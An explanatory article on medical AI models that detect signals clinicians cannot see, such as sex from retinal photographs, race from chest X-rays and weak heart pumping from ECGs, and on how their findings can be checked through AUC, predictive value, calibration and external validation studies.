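# Medical AI That Detects Signals Doctors Cannot See

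## What the machines read and how a finding can be checked

Neural networks are computer programs that learn a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. In medicine, some of them can use information in an image or recording that trained clinicians cannot find there. Such information is called an imperceptible signal. For example, a network can identify a patient's sex from a photograph of the back of the eye. Other networks can detect a weakly pumping heart from an ordinary heart tracing, or predict a patient's self-reported race from a chest X-ray. A signal may stop being imperceptible once somebody learns what to look for.

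These systems are hard to supervise because doctors can't see the signals they detect. A radiologist can examine a suspected tumour that software has outlined on a scan and disagree, but a doctor told that a normal-looking ECG shows a weak heart has nothing to examine. Whether the doctor can still check the finding depends on exactly what the software predicts and what other evidence exists.

### Eye photographs, chest X-rays and heart tracings

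A fundus photograph is a colour photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. It shows the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye; the macula, which provides sharp central vision; and the retina's blood vessels. Eye specialists use it mainly to look for damage from diabetes and for age-related disease of the macula. The retina can also show signs of disease elsewhere in the body. *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2017) mentions damage from high blood pressure and fragments of cholesterol. Specialists do not read the patient's sex from a fundus photograph.

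On a chest X-ray, bone appears white and air-filled lung appears dark. *AI alignment in medical imaging*, a study of bias in X-ray models, uses five common findings: an enlarged heart, fluid in the lung tissue, consolidation (air spaces filled with fluid or other material), collapse of part of a lung, and fluid around the lung. Radiologists do not look for race on an X-ray, and *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) describes a tacit but widespread belief among them that it is almost impossible to identify from an image.

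An ECG, or electrocardiogram, records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin, usually for ten seconds and from twelve viewpoints called leads. Clinicians use it to assess the heart's rhythm and the path of the electrical signal through the muscle, and to look for signs of a heart attack or poor blood supply. But an ECG measures voltage, which is only indirectly related to how much blood the heart pumps.

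The usual measure of how well the heart pumps is ejection fraction (EF), the percentage of blood that each beat pushes out of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber. If the chamber holds 120 millilitres and a beat expels 72, the EF is 60%. Definitions of a low EF differ. Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, sets the cutoff at 50% in its account of a screening trial. *Screening for cardiac contractile dysfunction using an artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiogram* (Attia, Kapa and colleagues, 2019) used 35% or less. The FDA (2025), which regulates medical devices in the US, cleared software that checks for an EF of 40% or less.

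Doctors normally measure EF with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart, which takes more time and equipment than an ECG. A person reading an ordinary ECG misses many weak hearts and raises many false alarms, according to the review *An Artificial Intelligence Analysis of Electrocardiograms*. Missed cases matter because doctors can treat a weakly pumping ventricle once they find it. Attia and colleagues estimate that 3–6% of the general population have the condition without symptoms.

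### Learning from a label obtained elsewhere

Because of how it is trained, a network can learn a sign that none of the people who train it can point to. A network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations that turns the pixel values of an image, or the voltages of an ECG, into an output such as the probability that the patient is male. Adjustable numbers called weights control the arithmetic. The network that Poplin and colleagues trained at Google had 22 million weights.

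Training starts from random weights, so the first outputs are worthless. For each image, the training software compares the output with the known answer, called the label, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Poplin and colleagues developed their models with nearly 1.8 million images from 284,335 patients. They set some of these images aside and stopped training when performance on them stopped improving, to guard against the models merely memorising the training images. They ran the final test on patients whose images had not been used in development.

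The label in this procedure does not have to come from the image. In many projects, specialists grade each picture and the network learns to reproduce their grades, which requires that someone can already see the sign. The studies relevant here took their labels from other sources. Poplin and colleagues used UK Biobank, a large British health study that recorded participants' sex, measured their blood pressure, and then followed them for hospital admissions and deaths. Attia and colleagues paired the ECGs of 44,959 patients with the EF from each patient's ultrasound scan. Obermeyer, Schubert and colleagues (2026), in *An ECG biomarker for sudden cardiac death discovered with deep learning*, linked ECGs from a Swedish region to death certificates and labelled each ECG by whether the patient died of cardiac causes outside hospital within a year of the recording. Gichoya and colleagues used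 patients' self-reported race.

No one marked a spot on an image in any of these cases. The labels came from ultrasound scans or death certificates, and the network learned whatever patterns in the data reduced its error in predicting them. This is why a network can outperform the people who built it, and why they may not know what it found. Those patterns can include shortcuts, which predict the label but are not signs of the condition, such as a mark left by a particular scanner.

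The network also learns the errors in its labels. Obermeyer and colleagues warn that a death certificate may list the heart's rhythm as the cause of a sudden death that was due to a stroke or lung failure. A model trained on such certificates could then flag people who would not be saved by a defibrillator, an implant that shocks the heart back into rhythm. Gichoya and colleagues treat race as a social, political and legal category, not a biological one, so a network that predicts it correctly has matched a person's stated identity, and that match should not be taken as a measurement of ancestry.

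### Scoring a model

Researchers judge a model by comparing its answers with a reference standard, an independent measurement or record used to determine which answers are right. For low EF, the reference standard is the ultrasound scan. External validation, which tests the model on data from a hospital or population it did not train on, is more demanding because a shortcut specific to one hospital will usually fail at another.

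The score that papers quote most often is the AUC, or "area under the curve". It is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random person who has the condition than to a random person who does not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC measures only how well the model ranks people. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, point out that if somebody divided every risk from a cancer model by 100, the AUC would not change, although women at high risk would appear safe. They add that no AUC is high enough to show, by itself, that a model is useful.

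To act on a score, a clinic needs a threshold above which it does something. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. Raising the threshold tends to increase specificity but reduce sensitivity. The review *Translational maturity of artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography varies across cardiovascular diseases* describes one external validation of an ECG network for low EF in which the chosen threshold gave a specificity of 97.4% and a sensitivity of only 26.9%. The network raised few false alarms but missed almost three-quarters of the people with low EF.

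A patient with a positive result wants to know how likely they are to have the condition. This is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who have the condition, and it can be surprisingly low. Suppose a health service screens 10,000 people, 2% of whom have a low EF, with a test whose sensitivity and specificity are both 86%. The population is invented, but the two rates are close to those Attia and colleagues reported.

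| | Low EF | EF not low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test flags | 172 | 1,372 | 1,544 |
| Test clears | 28 | 8,428 | 8,456 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The test finds 172 of the 200 weak hearts. It also wrongly flags 14% of the 9,800 other people, which makes 1,372 false alarms. The PPV is 172 divided by 1,544, or about 11%. A flagged person is therefore more than five times as likely as the average participant to have a low EF, and still probably does not have one. In general form, with *p* for the share of people who have the condition:

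PPV = (sensitivity × *p*) / (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

If *p* rises from 2% to 20%, as it might in a heart clinic, the same test reaches a PPV of about 61%. This is one reason hospital figures look better than screening results would. The review *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools* cites a PPV of 54.5% for an EF of 40% or less in one hospital dataset, but a model applied to the general public is unlikely to reach that figure.

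Whether eight false alarms for each true one is too many depends on what follows the alarm. An unnecessary ultrasound scan takes time and causes some worry, whereas implanting an unnecessary defibrillator requires an operation.

Some models report a percentage instead of a yes or no. These models need to be well calibrated, meaning that their predicted risks match observed frequencies. About 7% of the people given a 7% risk, for example, should go on to have the event. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) compares two British calculators of ten-year heart risk that ranked patients about equally well, with AUCs of 0.771 and 0.776, but the second overestimated risk. If treatment started at a predicted risk of 20%, the first calculator would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and the second would select 206. Choosing between them by AUC alone would therefore lead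 to overtreatment.

### Four ways to check a finding

A finding may be testable even when nobody can see the signal behind it. Clinicians and researchers can check a finding by looking at the same image again, by running a second test that measures the condition directly or waiting for the outcome, or by comparing predictions with results over many patients. An invisible signal rules out only the first check. How much the other checks can establish varies a good deal between sex, low ejection fraction (EF), heart risk and race.

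Sex is the simplest prediction to check because anyone with the patients' records can compare it with the recorded answer. Poplin and colleagues' neural network predicted sex from retinal photographs with an AUC of 0.97. Clinics don't need this prediction, but it shows that the photographs contain information that nobody had been reading from them.

Doctors can check a finding of low EF with an ultrasound scan, a test they already trust. The FDA-cleared software analyses ten seconds of a 12-lead ECG and returns one of three messages: low EF detected, low EF not detected, or error. Under its labelling, the result is not a stand-alone diagnosis, and a positive result may be a reason for further evaluation. The doctor who orders the scan does not have to understand the signal, or even believe in it. In the invented example, scanning all 1,544 flagged people would reveal every false alarm.

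However, only people with positive results are sent for a scan. The 28 missed cases among the 8,456 people whom the test cleared stay hidden until symptoms appear or a doctor orders a scan for another reason. The FDA labelling allows for this by stating that a negative result should not rule out further evaluation in a high-risk patient. Researchers can count missed cases only when people have had both tests regardless of the ECG model's result, as in the paired data of Attia and colleagues.

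A heart-risk percentage is harder to check, even after the patient's outcome is known. Suppose a model gives a woman a 7% risk of sudden cardiac death within a year. Whether she dies or survives, the outcome is consistent with a 7% risk, but also with a risk of 1% or 30%. The figure describes a group. Obermeyer and colleagues found a 7.0% annual rate of sudden cardiac death among patients whom their model flagged and who did not have defibrillators. Including patients with defibrillators would complicate the comparison, because the device can prevent deaths that would have supported the model's prediction.

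Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) write in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* that "truly individual risks do not exist". Their reason is the long-standing problem of reference classes. A woman may belong to the groups of 60-year-olds, smokers, people with ECGs like hers, and many others. Each group has its own rate of sudden death, and no fact about her makes any one of these rates her true risk.

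Barreñada and colleagues also trained 59,400 models to estimate the chance that an ovarian tumour was malignant, varying the method, the handling of the data, the hospital that supplied the patients and the random sample. They applied every model to the same 100 women. With 10,000 patients in each training set, the average AUC was above 0.9, but the middle 95% of the estimates for one woman still spanned 39 percentage points on average. On average, 11% of the models placed a woman's risk on the other side of the 10% treatment threshold from the majority. The argument about reference classes also applies to retinal photographs and ECGs, but these figures do not carry over directly, because malignancy was common in the data (37%), which widens such ranges, and the models used six clinical measurements and no images. Barreñada and colleagues think proven benefit across a population is enough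 to justify using a risk model, provided that doctor and patient treat the percentage as uncertain.

A second test can confirm an individual prediction only if it measures what the model predicted. An ultrasound scan measures EF, and a normal EF does not show that the model's warning was false. In the Swedish data, a low EF had not flagged 86.1% of the high-risk patients. Obermeyer told Scientific American, in *AI found a hidden heart-risk signal in 100-year-old ECG technology*, that "you don't have to believe the AI at all", because doctors can use a high-risk result to choose whom to examine further. That is sensible advice about what to do next, but it is not a way to verify the prediction.

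Race poses a different problem, because a network can use it without reporting it. If a network's output is "Black" or "Asian", anyone can compare that with the patient's own account. But a network bought to detect fluid around the lung reports only on fluid, even if race influenced the result. An ultrasound or CT scan can confirm the fluid in one patient but cannot show whether race contributed to the network's answer. Gichoya and colleagues call this kind of information "human-hidden but model-decipherable". Their experiments establish that networks can recognise race, but do not prove that a given diagnostic model relies on it.

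In this case the auditor can only compare results across many patients. A model can have a high overall AUC and still miss more disease in one racial group than in another, so the auditor has to calculate error rates for each group separately. That requires a dataset that records race, which is why Gichoya and colleagues recommend that medical imaging datasets include it where possible. The auditor could then tell from unequal error rates that the model serves some patients worse, but not why.

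## Prediction studies on eye photographs: sex, age and heart risk

Poplin and colleagues at Google trained a network to tell a patient's sex from a fundus photograph. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, call this "previously inconceivable to those who spent their careers looking at retinas". The Google study, released in draft in 2017 and published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in 2018, also reported that the photographs could predict heart attacks and similar events. Other groups have since repeated the sex result in several countries. It is much less clear how much the photographs add to what a doctor already knows about a patient's heart risk.

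### What the Google models predicted

Poplin and colleagues developed their models on eye photographs from two sources. UK Biobank supplied photographs from 48,101 people, about 90% of them white and most without diabetes. EyePACS, a US service that screens people with diabetes for eye disease, supplied photographs from another 236,234, most of them Hispanic. The team then tested the models on 12,026 other people from UK Biobank and 999 from EyePACS. Both test groups came from the same sources as the training data, so this was not external validation, but the models did about equally well on age and sex in two very different populations.

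| Prediction | Measure | Model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | AUC | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Current smoking | AUC | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Age | Average error, years | 3.26 | 7.06 |
| Systolic blood pressure | Average error, mmHg | 11.35 | 14.57 |
| HbA1c (average blood sugar over recent months) | Average error, percentage points | 1.39 | 1.67 |
| Body mass index | Average error | 3.29 | 3.62 |

The HbA1c figures come from EyePACS and the others from UK Biobank. For the last four rows, the baseline is the error from guessing the group's average for everyone. The model cut that error by more than half for age, by about a fifth for systolic pressure (the higher of the two blood pressure numbers) and by less than a tenth for body mass index. The paper's abstract gives a slightly smaller error for systolic pressure, 11.23 mmHg. The pressure estimates stopped rising once true pressure passed about 150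 mmHg, so the model tended to underestimate pressure in people with the most severe hypertension.

After finding signs of several heart disease risk factors in the photographs, the team trained another model to predict major cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks, within five years. It reached an AUC of 0.70 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.74). The interval is wide because few people had an event. UK Biobank recruited relatively healthy volunteers, and only 631 events occurred in the whole group within five years of the photograph. According to the paper's text, 150 of these were in the test group, but its results table lists 105 patients with events among 11,835. With either figure, the model had only about 500 events to learn from, compared with more than a quarter of a million people for predicting sex.

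### How much of the heart-risk prediction is age, sex and blood pressure

A network that can estimate age to within about three years, and sex almost perfectly, can predict heart attacks without detecting any sign of heart disease. Heart attacks are more common in older people and in men, so a model that only recognised old men would still score well above 0.5. Poplin and colleagues reported the comparisons needed to examine this possibility:

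| Information used to predict a cardiovascular event | AUC |
|---|---|
| Age alone | 0.66 |
| Systolic blood pressure alone | 0.66 |
| Photograph alone | 0.70 |
| Age, sex, systolic pressure, body mass index and smoking | 0.72 |
| Those five factors and the photograph | 0.73 |
| SCORE, a European risk calculator | 0.72 |
| SCORE and the photograph | 0.72 |

Adding the photograph to the usual risk factors raised the AUC by 0.01 in one comparison and not at all in the other. We would expect this if the network mostly recovered familiar risk factors from the image. But with so few events, these results cannot rule out that the photograph adds a modest amount of new information about the heart.

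Researchers working with Qatar Biobank, a national health study, later tested this explanation on other measurements. They trained networks on eye photographs of 3,000 Qatari citizens, whose average age was about 41, and checked whether each network was predicting its target directly or inferring it from age and sex. They scored the networks by R², the share of the variation between people that a prediction accounts for. An R² of 0 means the predictions are no better than guessing the average, and 1 means they are perfect.

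The clearest result was for testosterone, which the network appeared to predict fairly well, with an R² of 0.54. When the researchers trained separate networks on women and men, the R² fell to 0.03 and 0.04. Smaller samples could explain little of this drop, because training the network on a random half of the full data lowered the R² only to 0.48. The original network had been recognising sex and, in effect, giving each person a typical level for a man or a woman. It could hardly tell high testosterone from low within either sex. For age, the R² stayed at 0.89 for women and 0.86 for men, so the network wasn't relying on sex to predict age.

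The result for blood pressure was between these two. The network's accuracy varied with participants' sex, and for systolic pressure also with their age, which suggests that it partly relied on both. Yet it predicted blood pressure better than a formula that used only age and sex, so the photographs seem to contain some separate information about blood pressure. The same was true of HbA1c. The network could barely predict cholesterol, with an R² of 0.05 or less, although some participants were taking drugs that lower it.

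The Qatari researchers did not follow people to see who had a heart attack, so their results cannot show what fraction of the heart-risk prediction comes from age and sex. Together with the Google comparisons, the results suggest that most of the prediction comes from known risk factors. Eye photographs contain information about blood pressure beyond what age and sex predict, which is scientifically interesting, but a clinic can measure blood pressure with a cuff in a few minutes.

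A photograph could still be useful where other data are missing. Poplin and colleagues cite a US heart registry in which fewer than 30% of patients had the information needed for a ten-year risk score, mostly because their cholesterol was not recorded. A photograph requires no blood sample, but neither do the five factors in the table. A clinic can collect those with a few questions, a scale and a blood pressure cuff, and they predicted events at least as well as the photograph did. UK Biobank's cholesterol measurements were not available at the time, so the researchers could not compare the photograph with a calculator that uses them.

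### Why researchers study sex

Predicting sex avoids most of these difficulties. Korot and colleagues write that the task has "no inherent clinical utility", but it is a good way to test whether a network can find a sign that specialists do not know. Every photograph is labelled with the person's sex, whereas fewer than 1 in 100 people in the Google test group had a cardiovascular event. Men and women are also about equally common, so guessing is right about half the time.

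The sex labels are almost certain. UK Biobank takes each participant's sex from health service records, and some participants updated the entry themselves. In the test set that Korot and colleagues used, one photograph belonged to a person whose recorded sex differed from their genetic sex. The researchers counted the model's prediction as an error, although it matched the person's genetic sex. One photograph proves little, but no comparable test could settle a dispute over a heart-risk percentage.

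Researchers knew of some average differences between men's and women's eyes. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021) cites evidence that men have a thicker retina and a smaller fovea, the small pit at the centre of the macula that gives the sharpest vision. Korot and colleagues describe work by another group, who measured features such as blood vessel angles by hand in 111 young adults and predicted sex with an AUC of 0.78. But such average differences may be too small for a specialist to tell a person's sex by looking at one eye. Later experiments examined whether people can learn to do so.

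### Repeating the result in other eyes

Three studies published in 2021 trained new networks to predict sex, each on a different group of people.

| Study | People photographed | AUC for sex |
|---|---|---|
| Poplin and colleagues | UK volunteers and US diabetes patients | 0.97 |
| Korot and colleagues | UK volunteers | 0.93 |
| Betzler and colleagues | Malay, Indian and Chinese adults in Singapore | 0.94 per person, 0.87 per photograph |
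| Munk and colleagues | Patients of a Swiss university eye clinic | 0.80 |

These scores are not strictly comparable. In *Gender Prediction for a Multiethnic Population via Deep Learning*, Betzler, Yang and colleagues (2021) raised the AUC from 0.87 to 0.94 by combining the many photographs they had of each participant. The Qatari researchers reached 0.97 by averaging four photographs per person. Each team also trained its own network, so the studies confirm that retinas contain information about sex but do not show that any one network would work everywhere.

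Korot and colleagues, a team of clinicians, built a network that predicts sex from eye photographs. They wrote no code and used a Google service that designs and trains networks automatically. The network was right 86.5% of the time on UK Biobank photographs. When they tested it on 252 photographs from patients at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, accuracy fell to 78.6%.

Eye disease explains nearly all of that drop. The network was right in 85.4% of the 144 Moorfields photographs without disease at the fovea, almost the same as in UK Biobank, and in 69.4% of the 108 with it. If the network had depended on a peculiarity of UK Biobank's photographs, its accuracy should have fallen for healthy eyes too. This is fairly good evidence against a shortcut, but it is not conclusive, because the two sets came from similar cameras from the same company and some patients may have been in both.

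The Swiss study, by Munk and colleagues, made fewer exclusions. It used 135,667 photographs from the university eye clinic in Bern, covering the full range of diseases, and kept blurred images and those that missed the centre of the retina. Its network had an AUC of 0.80 for sex and an average error of 6.3 years for age, almost twice that of Google's network. They attribute the gap to the Google study having more uniform patients, no severe eye diseases such as end-stage glaucoma, and photographs that always showed the optic disc and macula.

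They tested the last of these explanations by sorting 260 of their network's predictions by what was visible in the photograph. The network was right in 145 of 206 cases when both the optic disc and the macula were clear. When neither was visible, it was right in 25 of 54, no better than chance.

In Singapore, Betzler and colleagues studied 172,170 photographs of 9,956 adults aged 40 or over. The AUC per person was 0.96 for those under 65 and 0.90 for older people. On photographs centred on the optic disc, the AUC was 0.91 for Malay and Chinese participants and 0.88 for Indian participants. Scarce training data, a common cause of such gaps, cannot explain this one, since Indian participants made up about a third of the training examinations. The study offers no other explanation.

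The studies also give some indication of where in the eye the sign is. Poplin and colleagues made saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced a model's output, and showed them to three ophthalmologists without saying which prediction each map was for. For sex, the doctors agreed that the map highlighted the optic disc in 78% of cases and the blood vessels in 71%. The maps came from smaller, separately trained networks, so they do not directly show how the more accurate network made its predictions.

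Testing the network on photographs that lack a region is more direct. Betzler and colleagues found 649 photographs in their test set that did not include the optic disc, and on these the AUC dropped to 0.69. The disc evidently matters, but the network still did better than chance without it. The results from Moorfields suggest that the fovea matters too. Betzler and colleagues conclude that both regions probably contribute, but cannot say which matters more. Knowing that the sign is somewhere around the optic disc also does not tell a doctor what to look for there.

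A doctor looking at the photograph might still be able to tell when to distrust the result. Even without seeing the sign of sex, an ophthalmologist can see that the fovea is diseased or that the photograph misses the optic disc, and both make an error more likely. Specialists' judgments of image quality are a less reliable guide. When Korot and colleagues ran their network on 714 photographs that specialists had rejected as too poor to grade, it still predicted sex correctly 77% of the time.

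### Retinal heart-risk tools in 2026

In Healio's *CV risk factors visible in retinal images* (2018), Lily Peng, one of the Google researchers, hoped that retinal photographs might one day add information about heart risk but said that "a lot of scientific work remains". Since then, at least two companies have taken retinal heart-risk software through regulatory review.

On 27 November 2026, the Seoul company Mediwhale announced its first FDA clearance for such software (Mediwhale, 2026). The product, Dr Noon CVD, is the first retinal-imaging AI cleared in the US to predict the ten-year risk of atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease, according to *FDA Clears Retinal AI for Heart Disease* (Yesil, 2026). Fatty deposits in the arteries cause this disease, which includes heart attacks and many strokes. The company already sold its technology outside the US. It had approval in the European Union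 and registrations in Australia, South Korea and four Southeast Asian countries, and by August 2024 it counted more than 7,500 patient cases at 57 medical institutions (Eyes On Eyecare, 2024).

The other company, Toku, makes software called CLAiR, which also estimates cardiovascular risk from photographs taken during a routine eye examination. Optometry Today's *Toku gains CE and UKCA marks for retinal image analysis technology* (2024) reported that Toku obtained the European and UK marks in February 2024. In March 2026 the American College of Cardiology (ACC) publicised the first prospective US study of CLAiR, for which researchers recruited and photographed people instead of using old records. Toku paid for the study and intended it to support an application to the FDA.

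ACC's *CLAiR System* (2026) describes a study that recruited participants at ten eye care and primary care sites. Half were women, 19% were Black and 26% were Hispanic, a far more varied group than UK Biobank's. The software could use 94% of the photographs. At the same visit, staff recorded each person's age, sex, smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol and entered them into a standard risk calculator. The calculator put 26% of participants at a ten-year risk of 7.5% or more, and the researchers judged the software by how well it identified this group. According to ACC's *With Help from AI, Eye Images Offer Window into Cardiovascular Risk* (2026), the software is not meant for pregnant people or those with advanced eye disease, which can alter the blood vessels in the eye.

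This design can show that a photograph is a good substitute for the calculator, but it cannot show that the photograph adds anything, because the reference standard is the calculator's estimate rather than actual heart attacks. Software that scored perfectly would classify every patient as the calculator does, so a doctor who had the calculator would learn nothing new from it. If the software detected early damage in someone the calculator rated as low risk, the study would count that as a false alarm.

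Yi, Rim and colleagues (2023) ran a similar test of Reti-CVD, Mediwhale software sold in some countries as Dr Noon. They used UK Biobank data to examine whether it could identify people whom three established calculators placed at intermediate or high risk. Researchers have also tested Reti-CVD retrospectively in high-risk patients, comparing those it rated as low, moderate and high risk. This comparison is closer to what a doctor needs to know, but older people have more heart attacks, so higher disease rates in the higher-risk groups would be informative only if they remained after accounting for age and the other standard factors.

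To find out whether the software adds to a standard risk score, researchers would have to follow people for years and compare how well the score predicts heart attacks with and without the photograph. The Google study made this comparison on a small scale, and the photograph added almost nothing. Even if prediction improved, better health would depend on whether a risk score leads patients to take preventive medicines and have fewer heart attacks. Yesil notes that the FDA's clearance does not establish that patients do better.

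For now, a doctor can check a retinal risk score by calculating the standard one. The photograph has saved a blood test at most if the two scores agree. When they differ, the photograph may have revealed something the calculator misses, or the software may be wrong. The doctor cannot determine which from studies that use the calculator as the reference standard.

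## Accuracy studies on ECGs: weak pumping and other hidden heart disease

ECG models are easier to test than retinal risk scores because an ultrasound scan can check a warning of low EF. Hospitals have kept many ECGs from patients who had a scan at around the same time, and researchers have used these pairs to train and test models for weak pumping, valve disease and other conditions. The models find most of the weak hearts in this group, but most of these patients had a scan because a doctor already had a reason to order one.

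### How a voltage trace can reveal weak pumping

Every heartbeat starts with an electrical signal that spreads through the heart muscle and makes it contract. An ECG records the combined signals of millions of muscle cells, as Attia, Harmon and colleagues explain in *Application of Artificial Intelligence to the Electrocardiogram*. The tall spike in each beat, the QRS complex, appears as the signal spreads through the ventricles. The lower bump after it, the T wave, appears as the ventricles recover.

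Some kinds of heart damage are known to affect both the electrical signal and the pumping. A heart attack leaves a scar, which cannot contract and also disturbs the signal's path. *Prognostic value of initial QRS analysis in anterior STEMI* describes patients who had a heart attack in the front wall, 20 of whom had an EF of 40% or less six months later. Those 20 patients' QRS complexes had averaged 106 milliseconds on arrival at hospital, compared with 95 in the other patients. When the 20 went home, their ECGs showed deeper and wider Q waves, the downward dips that scar tissue can produce. Valve disease also alters the ECG, because a narrowed or leaking valve overloads the heart. According to *Artificial intelligence in valvular heart disease*, this overload can enlarge the chambers and slow the signal.

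The idea that the ECG changes before pumping weakens is still conjecture. Siontis, Noseworthy and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography in cardiovascular disease management*, suggest that early changes in how muscle cells handle calcium, or in how the muscle relaxes, might alter the trace while EF is still normal. This is plausible because calcium helps shape each cell's electrical signal and triggers its contraction, but a high AUC does not confirm it. Attia, Harmon and colleagues note that nerve activity, body build and heart position probably influence the trace too. A model could therefore be using something that merely accompanies weak pumping.

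Hughes, Somani and colleagues (2024), in *Simple models vs. deep learning in detecting low ejection fraction*, examined how much of the information lies in measurements doctors already use. They trained several models on Stanford ECGs and tested them on 11,518 other Stanford patients, counting an EF below 35% as low.

| Information taken from the ECG | AUC |
|---|---|
| Height of the T wave in one lead | 0.77 |
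| Five familiar measurements in a simple formula | 0.86 |
| 555 automated measurements | 0.92 |
| The whole trace, read by a neural network | 0.94 |

The five measurements were heart rate, the height of the T wave in one lead, the width and depth of the QRS complex in another, and the QT interval, which runs from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave. A clinician could take all five by hand.

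Zhou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting low left ventricular ejection fraction from ECG*, reached a similar result with a different method. Their network first estimated the probability of each of 71 conventional ECG diagnoses, and a simpler model then used only those probabilities to predict an EF of 45% or less. The simpler model had an AUC of 0.884 on patients from New York and 0.868 on patients from Boston, and outperformed a public network trained directly on the traces. Unlike the five measurements at Stanford, these probabilities may still contain details that no cardiologist can see, because a network computed them.

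The ECG signs of low EF are therefore only partly invisible to doctors. A cardiologist can see a slightly wide QRS complex or a flattened T wave, but cannot reliably judge by eye how much several slight changes together raise the chance of a weak heart.

### The 2019 Mayo model and its false positives

Attia and colleagues tested their 2019 model on 52,870 Mayo Clinic patients who were not in its training data. It detected an EF of 35% or less with an AUC of 0.93, a sensitivity of 86.3% and a specificity of 85.7%. Siontis and colleagues describe a later Mayo study of 3,874 patients, in which the AUC was 0.918 and the sensitivity was 82.5%.

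The 2019 team also followed patients whom the model had flagged but whose scans showed no weak pumping, who would usually be counted as false positives. Over an average of 3.4 years, these patients developed a low EF at about four times the rate of patients the model had cleared (hazard ratio 4.1, 95% confidence interval 3.3 to 5.0). Paul Friedman, one of the researchers, said in an account carried by Medical Xpress (2019) that the model was "presumably" picking up very early changes in the ECG.

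Other studies have found the same pattern. The review *Deep learning for electrocardiogram interpretation* reports that an ECG model tested in Europe had "moderate success" at predicting later weakness in people with an EF of at least 50%. Another review, *Diagnostic AI and Cardiac Diseases*, describes a network that detected low EF from chest X-rays. People it flagged whose EF was normal were at high risk of developing a low EF later. An X-ray contains no electrical information, so early electrical changes cannot explain that result.

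The models may instead be detecting causes of a weak heart. A patient with a small heart scar or years of high blood pressure can have an abnormal ECG, a normal EF and a raised risk of a low EF later. Whether a model detects these causes or the first stage of the disease, the patients it flags would later develop a low EF more often than those it doesn't flag.

These flags were false positives for a low EF on the day of the scan, but they helped predict who would develop one later. But a fourfold risk does not mean that most of the wrongly flagged patients were early cases. If, hypothetically, 2% of cleared patients developed a low EF over the period, only about 8% of the wrongly flagged patients would.

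Counting every false positive as early disease would also make the model impossible to refute, because any normal scan could mean that the weakness had not appeared yet. A testable claim needs a number and a deadline, such as the share of flagged patients who will have a low EF within five years. Researchers would then have to rescan everyone on the same schedule, because patients who feel unwell are more likely to return for a scan. After a normal scan, a doctor knows that the heart is not weak now but still has to decide whether to scan again next year.

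### The commercial version at four US sites

Anumana licensed the Mayo model and turned it into a medical device that detects an EF of 40% or less. Carter, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Multisite, External Validation of an AI-Enabled ECG Algorithm*, tested the device on patients from Boston, New York, South Dakota and Utah. All the patients had an ECG and an ultrasound scan within 30 days of each other, and the developers had fixed the model and its threshold beforehand.

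Among 13,960 patients with usable ECGs, the AUC was 0.92, the sensitivity 84.5% and the specificity 83.6%. The PPV was 30.5%, far above the 11% in the invented screening example, mainly because 7.9% of these patients had a low EF, compared with 2% in the example. The device missed about 170 of the 1,096 patients with a low EF, or 1.6% of the patients it cleared.

The published figures imply that the device wrongly flagged about 2,110 people, of whom roughly 470 had an EF between 40% and 50%, which Mayo's own screening trial would count as low. The device flagged about half of all patients in that range, compared with 13.7% of those with an EF of 50% or more and 92.3% of those with an EF of 30% or less. It evidently responds to how weakly the heart pumps, although it reports only a yes or no.

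The main results exclude 2,040 of the 16,000 ECGs the sites supplied, because the software rejected them. Most of these came from machines with an incompatible filter setting. When Carter and colleagues counted every rejection as a wrong answer, sensitivity fell to 76.5% and specificity to 72.7%. This scoring is harsh, since the device gave no answer in these cases, but a hospital whose machines use an incompatible setting would benefit little from it.

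Accuracy did not differ noticeably by sex or race. The device missed more cases in people under 40, raised more false alarms in the oldest patients, and did worse in people with a history of heart failure or heart attack. Anumana paid for the study, and the authors include its employees and inventors of the model, though only Mayo Clinic had access to the data.

Results from other groups are similar. The meta-analysis *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Electrocardiography for the Detection of Heart Diseases* combined five external validations, including this one, with a total of 101,875 patients, and found a pooled sensitivity of 86% and specificity of 79%. However, *Validating ECG-Based Artificial Intelligence Models for Cardiomyopathy Detection in Obstetric Patients* tested two commercial models on 1,820 pregnant or recently pregnant women in four countries and found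 that sensitivity differed between sites.

### EchoNext and several diseases at once

In July 2025, researchers at Columbia University and the hospital group NewYork-Presbyterian described EchoNext in *Nature*. It estimates the chance that a patient has any of several structural heart diseases. *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools* lists them: an EF of 45% or less, a thickened left ventricle, a weak right ventricle, high pressure in the lung arteries, moderate or severe valve disease, and a moderate or large collection of fluid around the heart. One ultrasound scan can check for all of these, so a doctor does not need to know which one triggered the warning.

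Sources disagree on the size of its training dataset. NewYork-Presbyterian reports more than 1.2 million pairs of ECGs and ultrasound scans, and TechTarget reports more than 700,000. The larger figure appears to be the whole dataset. AJMC's *AI-Enhanced ECG Expands Access, Reduces Costs for Patients* (2025) reports 1,245,273 pairs from 230,318 patients. The team used 796,816 pairs from 149,819 patients for training and kept data from the other patients for tuning and testing.

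Along with the ECG trace, EchoNext receives the patient's age and sex and five standard ECG measurements (two heart rates and three time intervals). Its accuracy therefore reflects both what the network finds in the trace and facts that any doctor would have.

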